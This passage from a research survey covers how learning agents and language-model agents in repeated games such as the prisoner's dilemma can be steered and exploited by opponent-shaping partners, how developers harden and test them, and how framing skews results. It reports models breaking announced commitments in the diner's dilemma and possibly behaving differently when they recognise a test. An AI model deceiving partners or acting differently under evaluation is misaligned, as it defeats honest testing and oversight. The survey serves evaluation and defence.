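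These steps also work together in one training run. Weis and colleagues had agents play half of their episodes with one another and half with random partners, and the agents ended up cooperating. Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead. In one, they told each agent at the start who its partner was, so it didn't need to infer this from the partner's behaviour. In the other, they removed the random partners, so the agents played only with another learner.

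Both changes removed the reason to adapt within an episode, which seems to be why cooperation failed. A partner gains nothing by trying to influence an agent that doesn't adapt. So the flexibility that lets a partner extort these agents also helps them learn to cooperate. Weis and colleagues did not train a new exploiter against the finished agents, so the agents' cooperation with one another doesn't show that they would resist one.

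### A learned rule that exploits learners

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to find a shaping method instead of designing one. Their rule, DUOS, changes the agent's strategy after each 20-round match by adjusting how likely it is to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. DUOS uses only the agent's payoffs and record of play, without access to the partner's strategy or learning method. In the tests, each pairing lasted 50 matches and began with a random strategy.

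In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, DUOS and a naive learner each began by cooperating about half the time. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over all 50 matches, DUOS averaged 3.96 points a round and the learner averaged 0.90, which is less than the learner would have earned by always defecting.

Lee and colleagues then replayed the interaction with DUOS playing its final strategy from the first match. The learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS's return in the last match was 1.37, down from 4.39. So the exploitation came from how DUOS changed its strategy over time, and a tester who scripted only the final strategy would have found almost none of it.

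DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% near the end. This also held between copies from separate training runs. This cooperation is less surprising given that 40% of the initial training was self-play in which both copies received credit for their average return.

The next table gives average returns per round, except for the Coin Game (a version of Coins), where they are per step. DUOS played Chicken and Stag Hunt with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

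| Game | DUOS against naive learner | Naive learner against DUOS | DUOS against its copy | DUOS's tournament rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.96 | 0.90 | 2.93 | 1st of 9 |
| Matching pennies | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 2nd of 7 |
| Chicken | 3.51 | 1.74 | 2.92 | 3rd of 7 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.36 | 2.49 | 3.79 | 5th of 7 |
| Coin Game | 0.23 | −0.22 | 0.01 | 3rd of 5 |

Of the four methods that played all five games, DUOS had the best average after Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores. It earned less than its opponent in six of its eight prisoner's dilemma pairings, but the ranking is based on an agent's own points, not its margin of victory. DUOS would still lead without the naive learner, with 1.93 points a round to the runner-up's 1.83, so its lead did not come only from exploiting that opponent. In the Coin Game, however, the learned rule turned into ordinary reinforcement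 learning, so that result provides little evidence about shaping.

Chicken again shows the problem with pairing two Bullies. M-FOS and a later shaping method, SHAPER, had trained only against naive learners and kept daring. DUOS didn't yield to them, and no player in these pairings averaged more than 0.30 points. The naive learner yielded, got about 1 point a round against both M-FOS and SHAPER, and finished ahead of DUOS.

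Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS on Chicken itself and entered it in a tournament without SHAPER. This version yielded to M-FOS. Yielding raised its return in that pairing from 0.11 to 0.98 and its overall score from 1.81 to 2.11. But its exploitability, measured as a trained exploiter's gain over what tit-for-tat would earn against it, rose from 0.02 to 0.89.

### Shaping a language model

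*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) presents ShapeLLM, a method that adapts shaping to language models. Both players were copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained to give each move as a single word or letter. They played trials of five 20-round episodes. The learner updated its parameters after every episode, while the shaper updated only after the whole trial, using its total reward. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes that carried over between episodes.

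In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earned 4 points instead of the usual 5. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, earning 1 point each. When an ordinary learner instead played a shaper, a partner that steers its learning, the shaper averaged 3.96 points and the learner 0.10. A fixed extortioner always leaves its partner with an average of at least 1 point, which would limit its own average to about 3.67.

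The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut its cooperation sharply and held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating. It then slowly reduced its cooperation until it was exploiting the learner in nearly every round. Learners that started by mostly defecting needed a longer period of encouragement, but also ended up with almost nothing.

The shaper won the other competitive games too, by 0.99 to −0.99 in matching pennies and 2.98 to 1.01 in Chicken. The extra information in its prompt doesn't explain this, because the prisoner's dilemma still ended in mutual defection when an ordinary learner received a similar count for the current episode.

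Shaping can also help the learner. In Stag Hunt, a shaper and a learner got 3.96 points each, while two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each because most pairs settled on the safe but worse option. A high return for the shaper is therefore evidence of exploitation only if the learner's return has fallen.

These results show that a partner can steer a small language model very far, but they are probably close to a best case for the shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues tuned the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent, and it played its final games with the same learner it had trained with. The models couldn't talk to each other or reason before moving. A larger model might detect that it was losing, but a persuasive partner might steer it faster.

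### Testing an agent that can learn

To detect a steering partner, a tester must keep the agent learning, with the same update method and memory it will have when deployed. The interaction must also last long enough for the partner to regain what it gives up to encourage the agent. DUOS and its naive learner played 1,000 rounds, and a tester who stopped after the first 20 would have seen the two players cooperate about equally often.

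An average over the whole interaction can also mislead. Suppose a partner cooperates for 25 matches and then defects for 25, while the agent cooperates throughout. At the usual payoffs, the agent earns 3 points a round in the first half and 0 in the second. Its overall average of 1.5 looks better than mutual defection, although it is now earning the lowest possible score. Evaluations should therefore report both players' returns match by match, beside those of two ordinary learners over the same period.

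The strongest version of the test trains an exploiter against the agent's learning process. Lee and colleagues did this for DUOS by scoring exploiters on complete 100-match interactions. Each measurement required more than 600,000 such interactions, which is practical for a tiny network but not for a large language model. A check that needs less compute is to save the agent before and after it meets a partner suspected of shaping its learning, then run the same frozen-agent tests on both versions with new partners. If the later version concedes more, the suspected partner has also changed how the agent will treat others.

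## Making an agent harder to exploit, and what that costs

A developer who only wants a low exploitability score can get one with an agent that always defects. Protecting an agent while keeping the cooperation that made it useful is much harder. Most of the designs below used small neural networks that learned a single game, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the ideas and their drawbacks still apply.

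### Punishing a partner for what it gains

Tit-for-tat only works if an agent can tell which moves are defections. In Coins this is often unclear, because a player who walks towards a coin may never take it. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich dealt with this by judging a move by how much the partner gains from it. Their agent, amTFT, learns a cooperative policy that maximises the joint reward and a defecting policy that maximises its own. It switches between them during a game:

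1. Start with the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's moves, simulate how the game might continue from that move and from the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average score is its gain.
3. Add up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, defect for long enough to cost the partner more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1.
4. Reset the total and cooperate again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

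In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a partner that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points, then loses 2 in each round of punishment. If α is 1.5 and the threshold is zero, the punishment has to take away more than 3 points, so it lasts two rounds. A partner that always defects then earns 26 points over ten rounds, less than the 30 it would get by cooperating. But the agent earns only 6, compared with 9 for tit-for-tat, because it tries cooperating again after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α each time, which would make these attempts rarer.

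Another test of amTFT used a version of the video game Pong where scoring earns 1 point and takes 2 from the other player, so the players do best by hitting the ball gently back and forth. When paired with copies of themselves, unconditional cooperators averaged −1 point, amTFT agents −2 and defectors −7. Against a defector, the cooperators did 18 points worse than a defector would have, while amTFT did 1 point worse.

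Finally, they froze the agent in Coins and trained a selfish learner against it. The learner exploited a pure cooperator but learned to cooperate with amTFT. This test gives much stronger evidence than the match against a fixed defector, but they could not repeat it in Pong because training was unstable. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) continues this work with an agent that models its opponent and needs neither shared rewards nor a choice of partners.

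### Punishing a partner for how it learns

If both agents keep learning, a bad move may be an honest mistake by a partner that is still learning to cooperate. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) therefore proposes learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), in which the agent judges whether its partner is learning to cooperate. The agent compares two explanations of the partner's recent moves. In one, the partner is learning to maximise the joint reward. The other is more flexible and allows the partner to be learning anything. If the cooperative explanation fits clearly worse, the agent spends one 20-step episode trying to minimise the partner's reward.

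The developer must decide how much evidence the agent needs before it punishes. L-TFT repeats its comparison on many random resamples of the data and punishes if a large enough share of them favours the flexible explanation. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulates this test and defects whenever it expects to go unpunished. The table gives average rewards over 4,000 steps of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The exploiter in the table assumes that the agent punishes only if 95% of the resamples favour the flexible explanation.

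| Share required before punishing | Agent with its copy | Agent with the exploiter | Exploiter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | −1.24 | −0.91 | −1.81 |
| 75% | −1.12 | −1.21 | −1.35 |
| 95% | −1.11 | −1.41 | −0.98 |

The exploiter did well only when it had guessed the cutoff correctly. The most suspicious agent punished the exploiter heavily, but may have done slightly worse with a copy of itself. The standard errors are as high as 0.1, so that difference could be chance. In longer games, L-TFT settled into cooperation with other L-TFT agents and with the exploiters, whatever cutoffs the two sides used.

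Punishment can also reduce the agent's own reward. L-TFT kept punishing an ordinary selfish learner that never learned to cooperate, and so earned little itself.

### Training against a best responder

Developers can also build the exploiter into the training. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent against a "detective", a network that simulates how the agent would react to each possible move and then tries to maximise its own return. The method calculates how a change in the agent would change the detective's choices, so the agent can learn to make cooperation the detective's best option.

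They compared the result with POLA, an earlier opponent-shaping method, in a small version of Coins.

| Partner | Best-response shaping | POLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own copy | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Always Defect | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Search-based best responder | Partner cooperates fully | Partner profits by defecting |

A best responder can exploit POLA but not the other agent, even though POLA looks safer against Always Defect. A tester who used only that scripted defector would have ranked the two agents in the wrong order.

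Training an agent only against a best responder can make it do badly with its own copy. Aghajohari and colleagues also rewarded their agent for doing well with its copy. When they removed this reward in a six-round prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned to defect first and then copy its partner's previous move. This works well against a best responder. In the ten-round game, a best responder would accept the opening loss, cooperate through round nine and defect in round ten, which gives the agent 29 points. Ordinary tit-for-tat gets 27 from its own best responder. But two copies of the new agent would defect in every round and earn 10 each, instead of the 30 each they would earn by cooperating.

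*Learning to cooperate against ensembles of diverse opponents* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2023) applies a related idea to larger populations. Agents receive a bonus based on how a best-responding partner would react to them, so they don't need a separate model of each partner. When ten newcomers that defected 90% of the time joined a population of 20 agents, the original agents learned to resist them and still cooperated with one another. However, agents trained this way usually opened with defection and mildly exploited partners that learned naively, earning slightly more from them than the full-cooperation payoff. No new exploiter was trained against these agents, so they may have weaknesses that simple defectors wouldn't expose.

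### Training against many adversaries

An agent that trains against one adversary may learn to stop only that adversary's attack. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave instead trained an agent against a population of opponents. One of their tests used Laser Tag, a game where two players score by tagging each other with a beam. A new attacker needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent that had faced 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play.

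This protection took 81 times as much computation as self-play, because it required training 80 opponents along with the agent. It was also temporary, since attackers that trained for longer eventually beat the population-trained agents, although longer training made attackers worse on average against the self-play agents. In a simpler game about guarding a target, training with two opponents helped considerably, and using 4, 8 or 16 brought no further improvement.

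Both games are zero-sum, so the agents had no cooperation to lose. In a social dilemma, an agent that trained only with defectors would learn to defect, so the population must also include partners worth cooperating with. The Advantage Alignment agents in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, for example, trained with current and earlier versions of themselves.

### Hedging against a wrong model of the partner

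An agent with a model of its partner's habits can profit from them, but it becomes exploitable if the model is wrong. A restricted Nash response is a compromise between using the model and playing safe. The agent assumes that its partner behaves as modeled with probability p and is otherwise free to play as well as it can. The agent can't tell which case it is in, so it chooses a single strategy for both. When p is 0, it plays an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when p is 1, it best-responds to its model.

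For example, an agent playing rock-paper-scissors might believe that its partner always throws rock.

| Value of p | Agent's strategy | Average win if the model is right | Worst average loss if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/3 | All three equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

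The middle strategy gets two-thirds of the possible profit with one-third of the risk. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, the 2007 paper that introduced the method, reported a similar benefit in poker. The resulting strategies still exploited an opponent's suspected habit but were much more robust than ordinary best responses.

The agent still has to choose p. Li and Huang's 2026 method adjusts p as evidence accumulates. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and tracks how often its opponent takes each action. It changes its model of the opponent only when a frequency is clearly outside the equilibrium range, and then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data. It then tries higher values of p, calculates exactly how exploitable each resulting strategy is, and uses only those whose exploitability stays within a fixed limit.

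The test used Leduc, a small poker game, with an exploitability budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Against 24 scripted opponents, the agent ended up winning 0.209 chips a hand more than equilibrium play. A cruder method used the same data but played a full best response to its model half of the time. It won slightly more, at 0.227 chips a hand above equilibrium play, but its strategies were exploitable by up to 2.04 chips a hand, almost 14 times the budget.

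The budget also limited the agent's losses when an opponent pretended to be weak and then turned on it. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget. However, this caution made the agent slower to exploit opponents. Among 12 opponents whose errors were small and widespread, it found enough evidence to exploit only one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

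The guarantee holds only for zero-sum games and would be hard to extend to a social dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, so an agent that started from equilibrium play would never give its partner a reason to cooperate.

### One mistake between two reciprocators

Retaliation protects an agent from defectors, but it can disrupt cooperation between two cooperators if either makes a mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 they would each earn by cooperating.

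A second mistake can be worse. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect in that round. They then copy each other's defection and earn 1 point a round until one of them cooperates by mistake. Even if mistakes are very rare, two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 points a round in a long enough game if accidental cooperation is as likely as accidental defection. They spend about a quarter of the time both cooperating, half alternating and a quarter both defecting. Errors also help defectors, according to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), because Always Defect can then exploit tit-for-tat's one-round delay repeatedly rather than once.

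The usual fix is to forgive some defections. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes each strategy in a simple class by two probabilities, that of cooperating after the partner cooperates and that of cooperating after the partner defects. Tit-for-tat sets these to 1 and 0. Generous tit-for-tat keeps the first at 1 but raises the second above 0, so eventually one player responds to a defection by cooperating, and both return to cooperation.

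A partner can exploit this generosity. The table compares several forgiveness rates in a long game with the usual payoffs. The last two columns assume that no further mistakes occur.

| Chance of forgiving a defection | Average number of retaliations after one mistake | Points a round for a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating | Agent's points a round against Always Defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
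| 0 | Never stops | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.65 | 0.9 |
| One-third | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.25 | 0.5 |

With these payoffs, an agent can forgive up to a third of defections without giving a best responder any reason to defect. Above that limit, a partner earns more by defecting every other round than the 3 points a round it gets by always cooperating. Each increase in forgiveness also loses the agent points against an unconditional defector. A tester could compare this limit with a model's forgiveness rate, which both Affonso and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) measure.

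Another approach is to retaliate only when a partner's record looks suspicious. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who have agreed to choose their moves at random in fixed proportions. If a partner has promised to cooperate in 90% of rounds, a single defection doesn't show that they broke the agreement. Each player therefore runs a statistical test on the other's moves and punishes permanently once the evidence of a violation is strong enough.

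They prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation this way, but both of their tests have limits. One checks the record after every round and keeps the chance of ever punishing a loyal partner below a chosen limit, but it covers only partners that deviate in the same way throughout. The other checks separate blocks of rounds and can handle a partner that changes its behaviour, but it doesn't limit false alarms over the whole game. If each block had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an agent would have a 64% chance of wrongly ending cooperation within 20 blocks.

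### Two ideas of a fair split

Agents can also end up punishing each other when neither has made a mistake. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, examined games with several reasonable ways to cooperate. One of their examples has these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
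| --- | --- | --- |
| First player chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players choose B, their total payoff is highest. If both choose S, they split the payoff equally and the worse-off player does better. A coin toss between these two outcomes gives the Nash bargaining solution. Each choice can be defended on principle, but if one agent insists on B and the other on S, both get nothing.

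In a more complicated version of Coins, two players can collect some coins only by working together, and one player benefits more from these shared coins. Maximizing the total reward means always going for the shared coins, while a norm of equality allows the disadvantaged player to sometimes take a coin for itself. Stastny and colleagues trained amTFT with each of these norms and found that it sometimes treated a partner's attempt to even out the rewards as defection and punished it.

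They scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the norms. Pairs with the same norm scored 0.82 or 0.95. Pairs with different norms scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles but 0.92 in the other, probably because the norms conflict only when the disadvantaged player expects compensation and the advantaged player doesn't accept this. If the advantaged player would allow compensation but its partner never asks for it, there is no conflict. A tester who tried only the second arrangement would have missed the problem.

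The proposed remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable norms. If the partner seems to be following another norm on the list, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that it still classifies as defection. The arrangement that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when one agent accepted both norms and 0.91 when the other did.

But a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility. In the B and S game, a first player that accepts both norms will end up choosing S with a partner that insists on it, and will get 2 points instead of 4. That is better than getting nothing, but the partner gains by refusing to compromise.

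Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in such games. If each agent follows an equilibrium strategy for the norm it prefers, the first player can average at most 2 points a round and the second at most 1. Under either norm, each player gets at least that much and one of them gets more. To do better with a partner that holds a different norm, an agent has to give up its equilibrium strategy, which may let a partner exploit it.

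### Retesting the changed agent

A developer who hardens an agent therefore has to check both that the change worked and whether it made the agent worse in other ways. As with the repaired Go programs, rerunning the old exploiter is not enough. Czempin and Gleave describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained an agent against one adversary. The agent learned to resist that adversary, but a newly trained one could still beat it, and the agent played worse against ordinary opponents than before.

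After any change in the agent's training or any new instructions, a new exploiter should train from scratch against the final version of the agent. Such instructions include the rules that Wang and colleagues' bargaining agents drew from failed negotiations.

The agent should also play with cooperative partners, including a copy of itself, because an agent that opens with defection can do very well against a best responder and still never cooperate with itself. Some of these games should include accidental defections, since two unforgiving agents may score perfectly until one of them defects by mistake. Some unfamiliar partners should have different but reasonable ideas of a fair split, and the agent should play with them in both roles. An agent that withstands every exploiter but punishes these partners has lost some of the cooperation the developer was trying to protect.

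## Telling pliability from generosity, incompetence and test artefacts

A score measures how much an agent gave up, but a developer has to know why before trying to change the agent's behaviour. Training an agent to bargain harder won't help if it misread the payoffs, and could do harm if it was being generous on purpose.

Suppose an agent and a partner are dividing 100 points. If the agent refuses the partner's offer, it gets 40 points and the partner gets nothing. The partner offers 20 and the agent accepts, so it gets 20 points less than if it had refused. At least five explanations fit this result, and a tester can check each one by changing the test.

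| Why the agent may have accepted | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It yields to pressure | A random device picks the same offer, and the partner stays silent | The agent refuses |
| It values the partner's gain | The game's description makes the partner poor in some runs and rich in others | The agent accepts more often when the partner is poor |
| It miscalculated | The agent works out what each choice pays before choosing | It gets the sums wrong, and refuses once the tester corrects them |
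| Someone misled it about the rules | The tester confirms the rules through a channel the partner can't write to | The agent refuses |
| It recognised a test | The same payoffs appear in an unfamiliar setting | The agent refuses |

Several of these can be true at once, so the tester should change one thing at a time and run each version many times.

### Pressure or generosity

With the random device, the partner makes no demand but still gets 80 points if the agent accepts. An agent that accepts with or without the demand was probably not giving in to the partner's insistence.

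The tester can also ask the agent for a private plan before the partner says anything. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote down a plan, announced a move publicly and then chose their real move. If an agent plans to refuse 20 points but accepts them after the partner's messages, the messages probably changed its choice. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written plan may not reflect what drives its decision.

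Generosity is a plausible explanation here because accepting raises the players' total from 40 points to 100. If the agent values each of the partner's points at w of its own, accepting is worth 20 + 80w to it and refusing is worth 40. It should therefore accept whenever w is above 0.25, which requires only a fairly modest concern for the partner.

Varying the partner's need tests whether an agent concedes out of generosity or pliability. But a partner that says it is in need also puts pressure on the agent, so the tester should tell the agent about the need while the partner stays silent.

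A dictator game involves no bargaining, because one player divides the money and the other can't respond. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) points out that any giving is therefore non-strategic. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version in which the recipient gets only 25 cents of each dollar given up. With $100 to divide, an agent that maximizes the total payoff should give nothing, while one that equalizes payoffs should give up $80, leaving each player with $20. An agent that still gives up $50 may be following a habit.

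In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents can send others useful information without giving anything up. An agent that withholds such help is unlikely to be accepting bad deals out of generosity.

### Miscalculation and misread rules

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used the 40-point refusal payment to test twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. To make sure every model faced low offers, the study presented nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points, 20 times each. It ran the full set once with no payment for refusing and once with the 40-point payment.

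Only the one model trained to reason set its acceptance threshold where the 40-point payment required. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. The overall rejection rate would not reveal these differences, because six of the nine offers were below 40, and an agent that refused six offers at random would have the same rate as one that refused exactly those six.

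A threshold that moves only part of the way may reflect generosity rather than a mistake. If the partner gets nothing after a refusal, an agent that values the partner's points at a tenth of its own should accept any offer above about 33. Testers therefore need to combine the fixed offers with a test of generosity.

Comprehension checks are also limited, because an agent may have the right information and not use it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a model's estimate of its opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity. In repeated two-action games, the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's play covered only 34% of the distance between random choice and the best possible play.

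A tester can check this separately by giving the agent the strategy and asking it only to carry it out, as Foster did with random choices. In the example, the tester would tell the agent to refuse any offer below 40. If the agent still accepts 20 from a silent partner, it has a problem following instructions, which explains the result without assuming generosity or poor arithmetic.

The agent's stated reasons are an easy way to get a first guess at why it acted as it did. Tewolde and colleagues had a language model sort agents' explanations into categories that included maximising everyone's total payoff, following social norms and misunderstanding the rules. But explanations can't replace the controls, because Sobotka and colleagues found that models' verbal answers about hidden facts in a game were usually less accurate than estimates decoded from their internal activity.

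An agent that has misread the rules is harder to identify. Shi and colleagues tested groups of five agents in the diner's dilemma, where everyone splits the bill equally and each agent gains by ordering the expensive meal. Each agent earns 3 points if all five order the cheap meal and 2 if all five order the expensive one. When one Llama-4-Maverick agent announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged 0.82 points and they averaged 2.37. With four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62.

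Shi and colleagues think Llama treated the others' announcements as promises, ordering cheaply when the others said they would. Their self-play results make it doubtful that Llama was simply following announcements. Five copies of Llama nearly always announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, averaging 2.99 points, whereas a model that simply followed announcements would have ordered the expensive meal. Llama may be pliable, ordering cheaply whatever the others announce. Telling every agent that announcements aren't binding would help separate the two explanations, but Shi and colleagues leave that test to future work.

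### Familiar games and recognised tests

A model may also be repeating what it has read. The ultimatum game is a standard experiment, and Tak and colleagues suggest that models' familiarity with it may explain why emotional prompts affected their play so consistently. One of Bin Tareaf's models set a threshold for accepting offers only when refusing earned 40 points, and that threshold matched the level typical of people.

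Language models can do much worse on unfamiliar versions of a game. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), success fell to 34% when the games were anonymous tables with two moves per player, to 18% with three moves and to 2% with five.

Disguising a test game works only if it removes the cue that triggers cooperation. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos' experiments, the larger models kept cooperating when the prompt no longer named the prisoner's dilemma and when the payoffs were on a different scale. They stopped cooperating consistently only when the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were replaced, as described earlier. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute this to a mechanism triggered by those words "rather than missing competence". Their other results support the existence of such a mechanism but don't support ruling out missing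 competence. In 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, Qwen2.5-72B came close to equilibrium play in 42%, and Llama-3-70B in none.

A model can also recognise a disguised game without mentioning it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways and counted how often models named it in their reasoning. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro named the game consistently, and the paper treats all its counts as lower bounds.

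Bin Tareaf's alternative is to name the experiment in the prompt. If this doesn't change the agent's choices, recognising the game is unlikely to explain them. This test tells us less about whether the agent thinks someone is evaluating it, since an agent can suspect that in any setting.

### The argument over toy games

The Cooperative AI Foundation gives several reasons to doubt that toy dilemmas can show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are too simple, but more complex ones make it hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Small changes in framing affect the results, and the classic games probably appear in the training data. Models may also behave differently when they detect an evaluation, which is especially likely if the scenario is very unlike their usual tasks.

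The Foundation also argues that current agents aren't very strategic or goal-directed. An agent might cooperate because it hasn't noticed that it could gain by defecting, and a more capable successor might notice. This objection now seems weaker for the strongest models. GPT-5.2 broke its announcement in 96.7% of its decisions in the diner's dilemma, and its private plan nearly always described the deviation beforehand.

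The Foundation proposes studying separate properties of agents, such as altruism, trustworthiness, the ability to judge whom to trust, and exploitability. Researchers would measure each property with many tasks, which makes it easier to separate the property from the effects of framing and reasoning ability. They would study separately how each property affects what happens when agents interact. The Foundation admits that the results might depend on exactly how researchers define the properties.

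The best argument for keeping games is that their payoffs are exact. Nobody has to judge whether accepting 20 points instead of 40 left the agent worse off, and another laboratory can repeat the offer. In a small game, a tester can also calculate the best response. Testers can randomise the payoffs to generate games that no model has seen.

Failing a simple game can also be more informative than passing it, because an agent that refuses a bad split may still lose a complicated negotiation. If an agent accepts the split in every version of the test, the complexity of the task can't explain why.

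The two approaches are compatible because measuring exploitability requires a partner and something at stake. The Foundation itself considers scenarios useful for checking predictions. For example, researchers could measure how often an agent accepts low offers across many tasks, use that rate to predict what it will earn in a simulated market, and then run the market to check the prediction.

### How much wording can change

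The October 2026 robustness audit by Ye and colleagues supports the Foundation's concern about framing. It varied the layout of the agents' strategic instructions, the description of the game and the format of the history. The table gives the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two versions when each model played a copy of itself. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

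| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout of instructions | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2's 75-point difference is the gap between prose and bulleted instructions mentioned earlier. The bulleted list was worded slightly differently from the prose, but a table with almost the same wording as the list produced about as much cooperation as the prose.

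Even the baseline varied between tests. With the prose instructions, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time in the layout test. Another test used the same instructions, but its standard description can't have produced more than 80.7% cooperation, because describing the moves as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person raised the rate by 19.3 points. The standard description told agents to maximise their total points, which may explain the difference.

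Parsing replies can also create artefacts. Ye and colleagues' program recorded a defection if it couldn't interpret a reply after one retry, so a formatting error would look like hostility.

Most changes in presentation may be harmless, but a tester can't know in advance which ones will matter. In the models Bin Tareaf tested, presenting the same information differently changed behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the agents were told or how the experiment worked did so in 56 of 111. Yet simply listing the two moves in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 points.

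### Whose money is it?

An agent that accepts a bad split of its own points may be generous. If it is bargaining for a client who asked for the best price, the same choice is a failure to follow instructions, even if the agent means to be generous. An agent whose client wants to treat the other side fairly would fail by taking the whole surplus. A tester can repeat the same offer with each of these instructions and see whether the agent's choice changes.

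*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) examines what people consider appropriate when a model acts for someone. In two experiments, 2,658 people in the UK and US rated possible choices and earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, so the results measure shared norms more than private opinions.

In the US experiment, people did not rate a language model's refusals on someone's behalf significantly differently from a person's. This suggests a developer needn't make an agent accept low offers just to seem polite. A small difference is still possible, because for offers of 0 to 2 out of 10, ratings of the model's refusals were about 0.1 lower on a scale from −1 to 1, though these differences weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

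The evidence on excessive generosity is less direct. People considered it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half the money when it came from a model acting for someone than when it came from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people dislike a model being too generous at its user's expense, but the participants rated the refusal, not the offer. In the UK experiment, where participants rated the division itself, a model that gave away £8 or more of £10 did not score significantly lower than a person who did the same.

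### What a report should include

The following invented report describes an agent that sells for a client who will accept no less than 60. Buyers will pay up to 100, so the surplus is 40.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Model and date | Exact version, reasoning setting and temperature, tested 1–3 December 2026 |
| Instructions | Full prompt, including what the client wants, in three wordings and two layouts |
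| Exploiter's budget and access | 600 games of prompt search, with access to offers and messages but not to the agent's reasoning or parameters |
| Number of episodes | 300 fresh games, 50 for each combination of wording and layout, with unreadable replies counted separately |
| Baseline | A copy of the agent, as buyer, gains 20 |
| Average result | The exploiter gains 26 and the agent gains 10, with a deal in 90% of games |
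| Worst results | The agent averages 2 with one combination of wording and layout, and its worst sale is 5 below the client's limit |

The exploiter gains 6 more than a copy of the agent would, while the agent averages only half of what an equal split would give it. We need both numbers because some of the agent's loss comes from failed deals. The exploiter's budget matters because its profit is only a lower bound on what a better exploiter could gain.

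Ye and colleagues recommend deciding before the test which changes to try and how much the result may vary before the claim fails. If the claim here were that the agent keeps at least a fifth of the surplus, or 8 points, the overall average of 10 would support it, but the worst combination would show that the claim depends on how the prompt is written.

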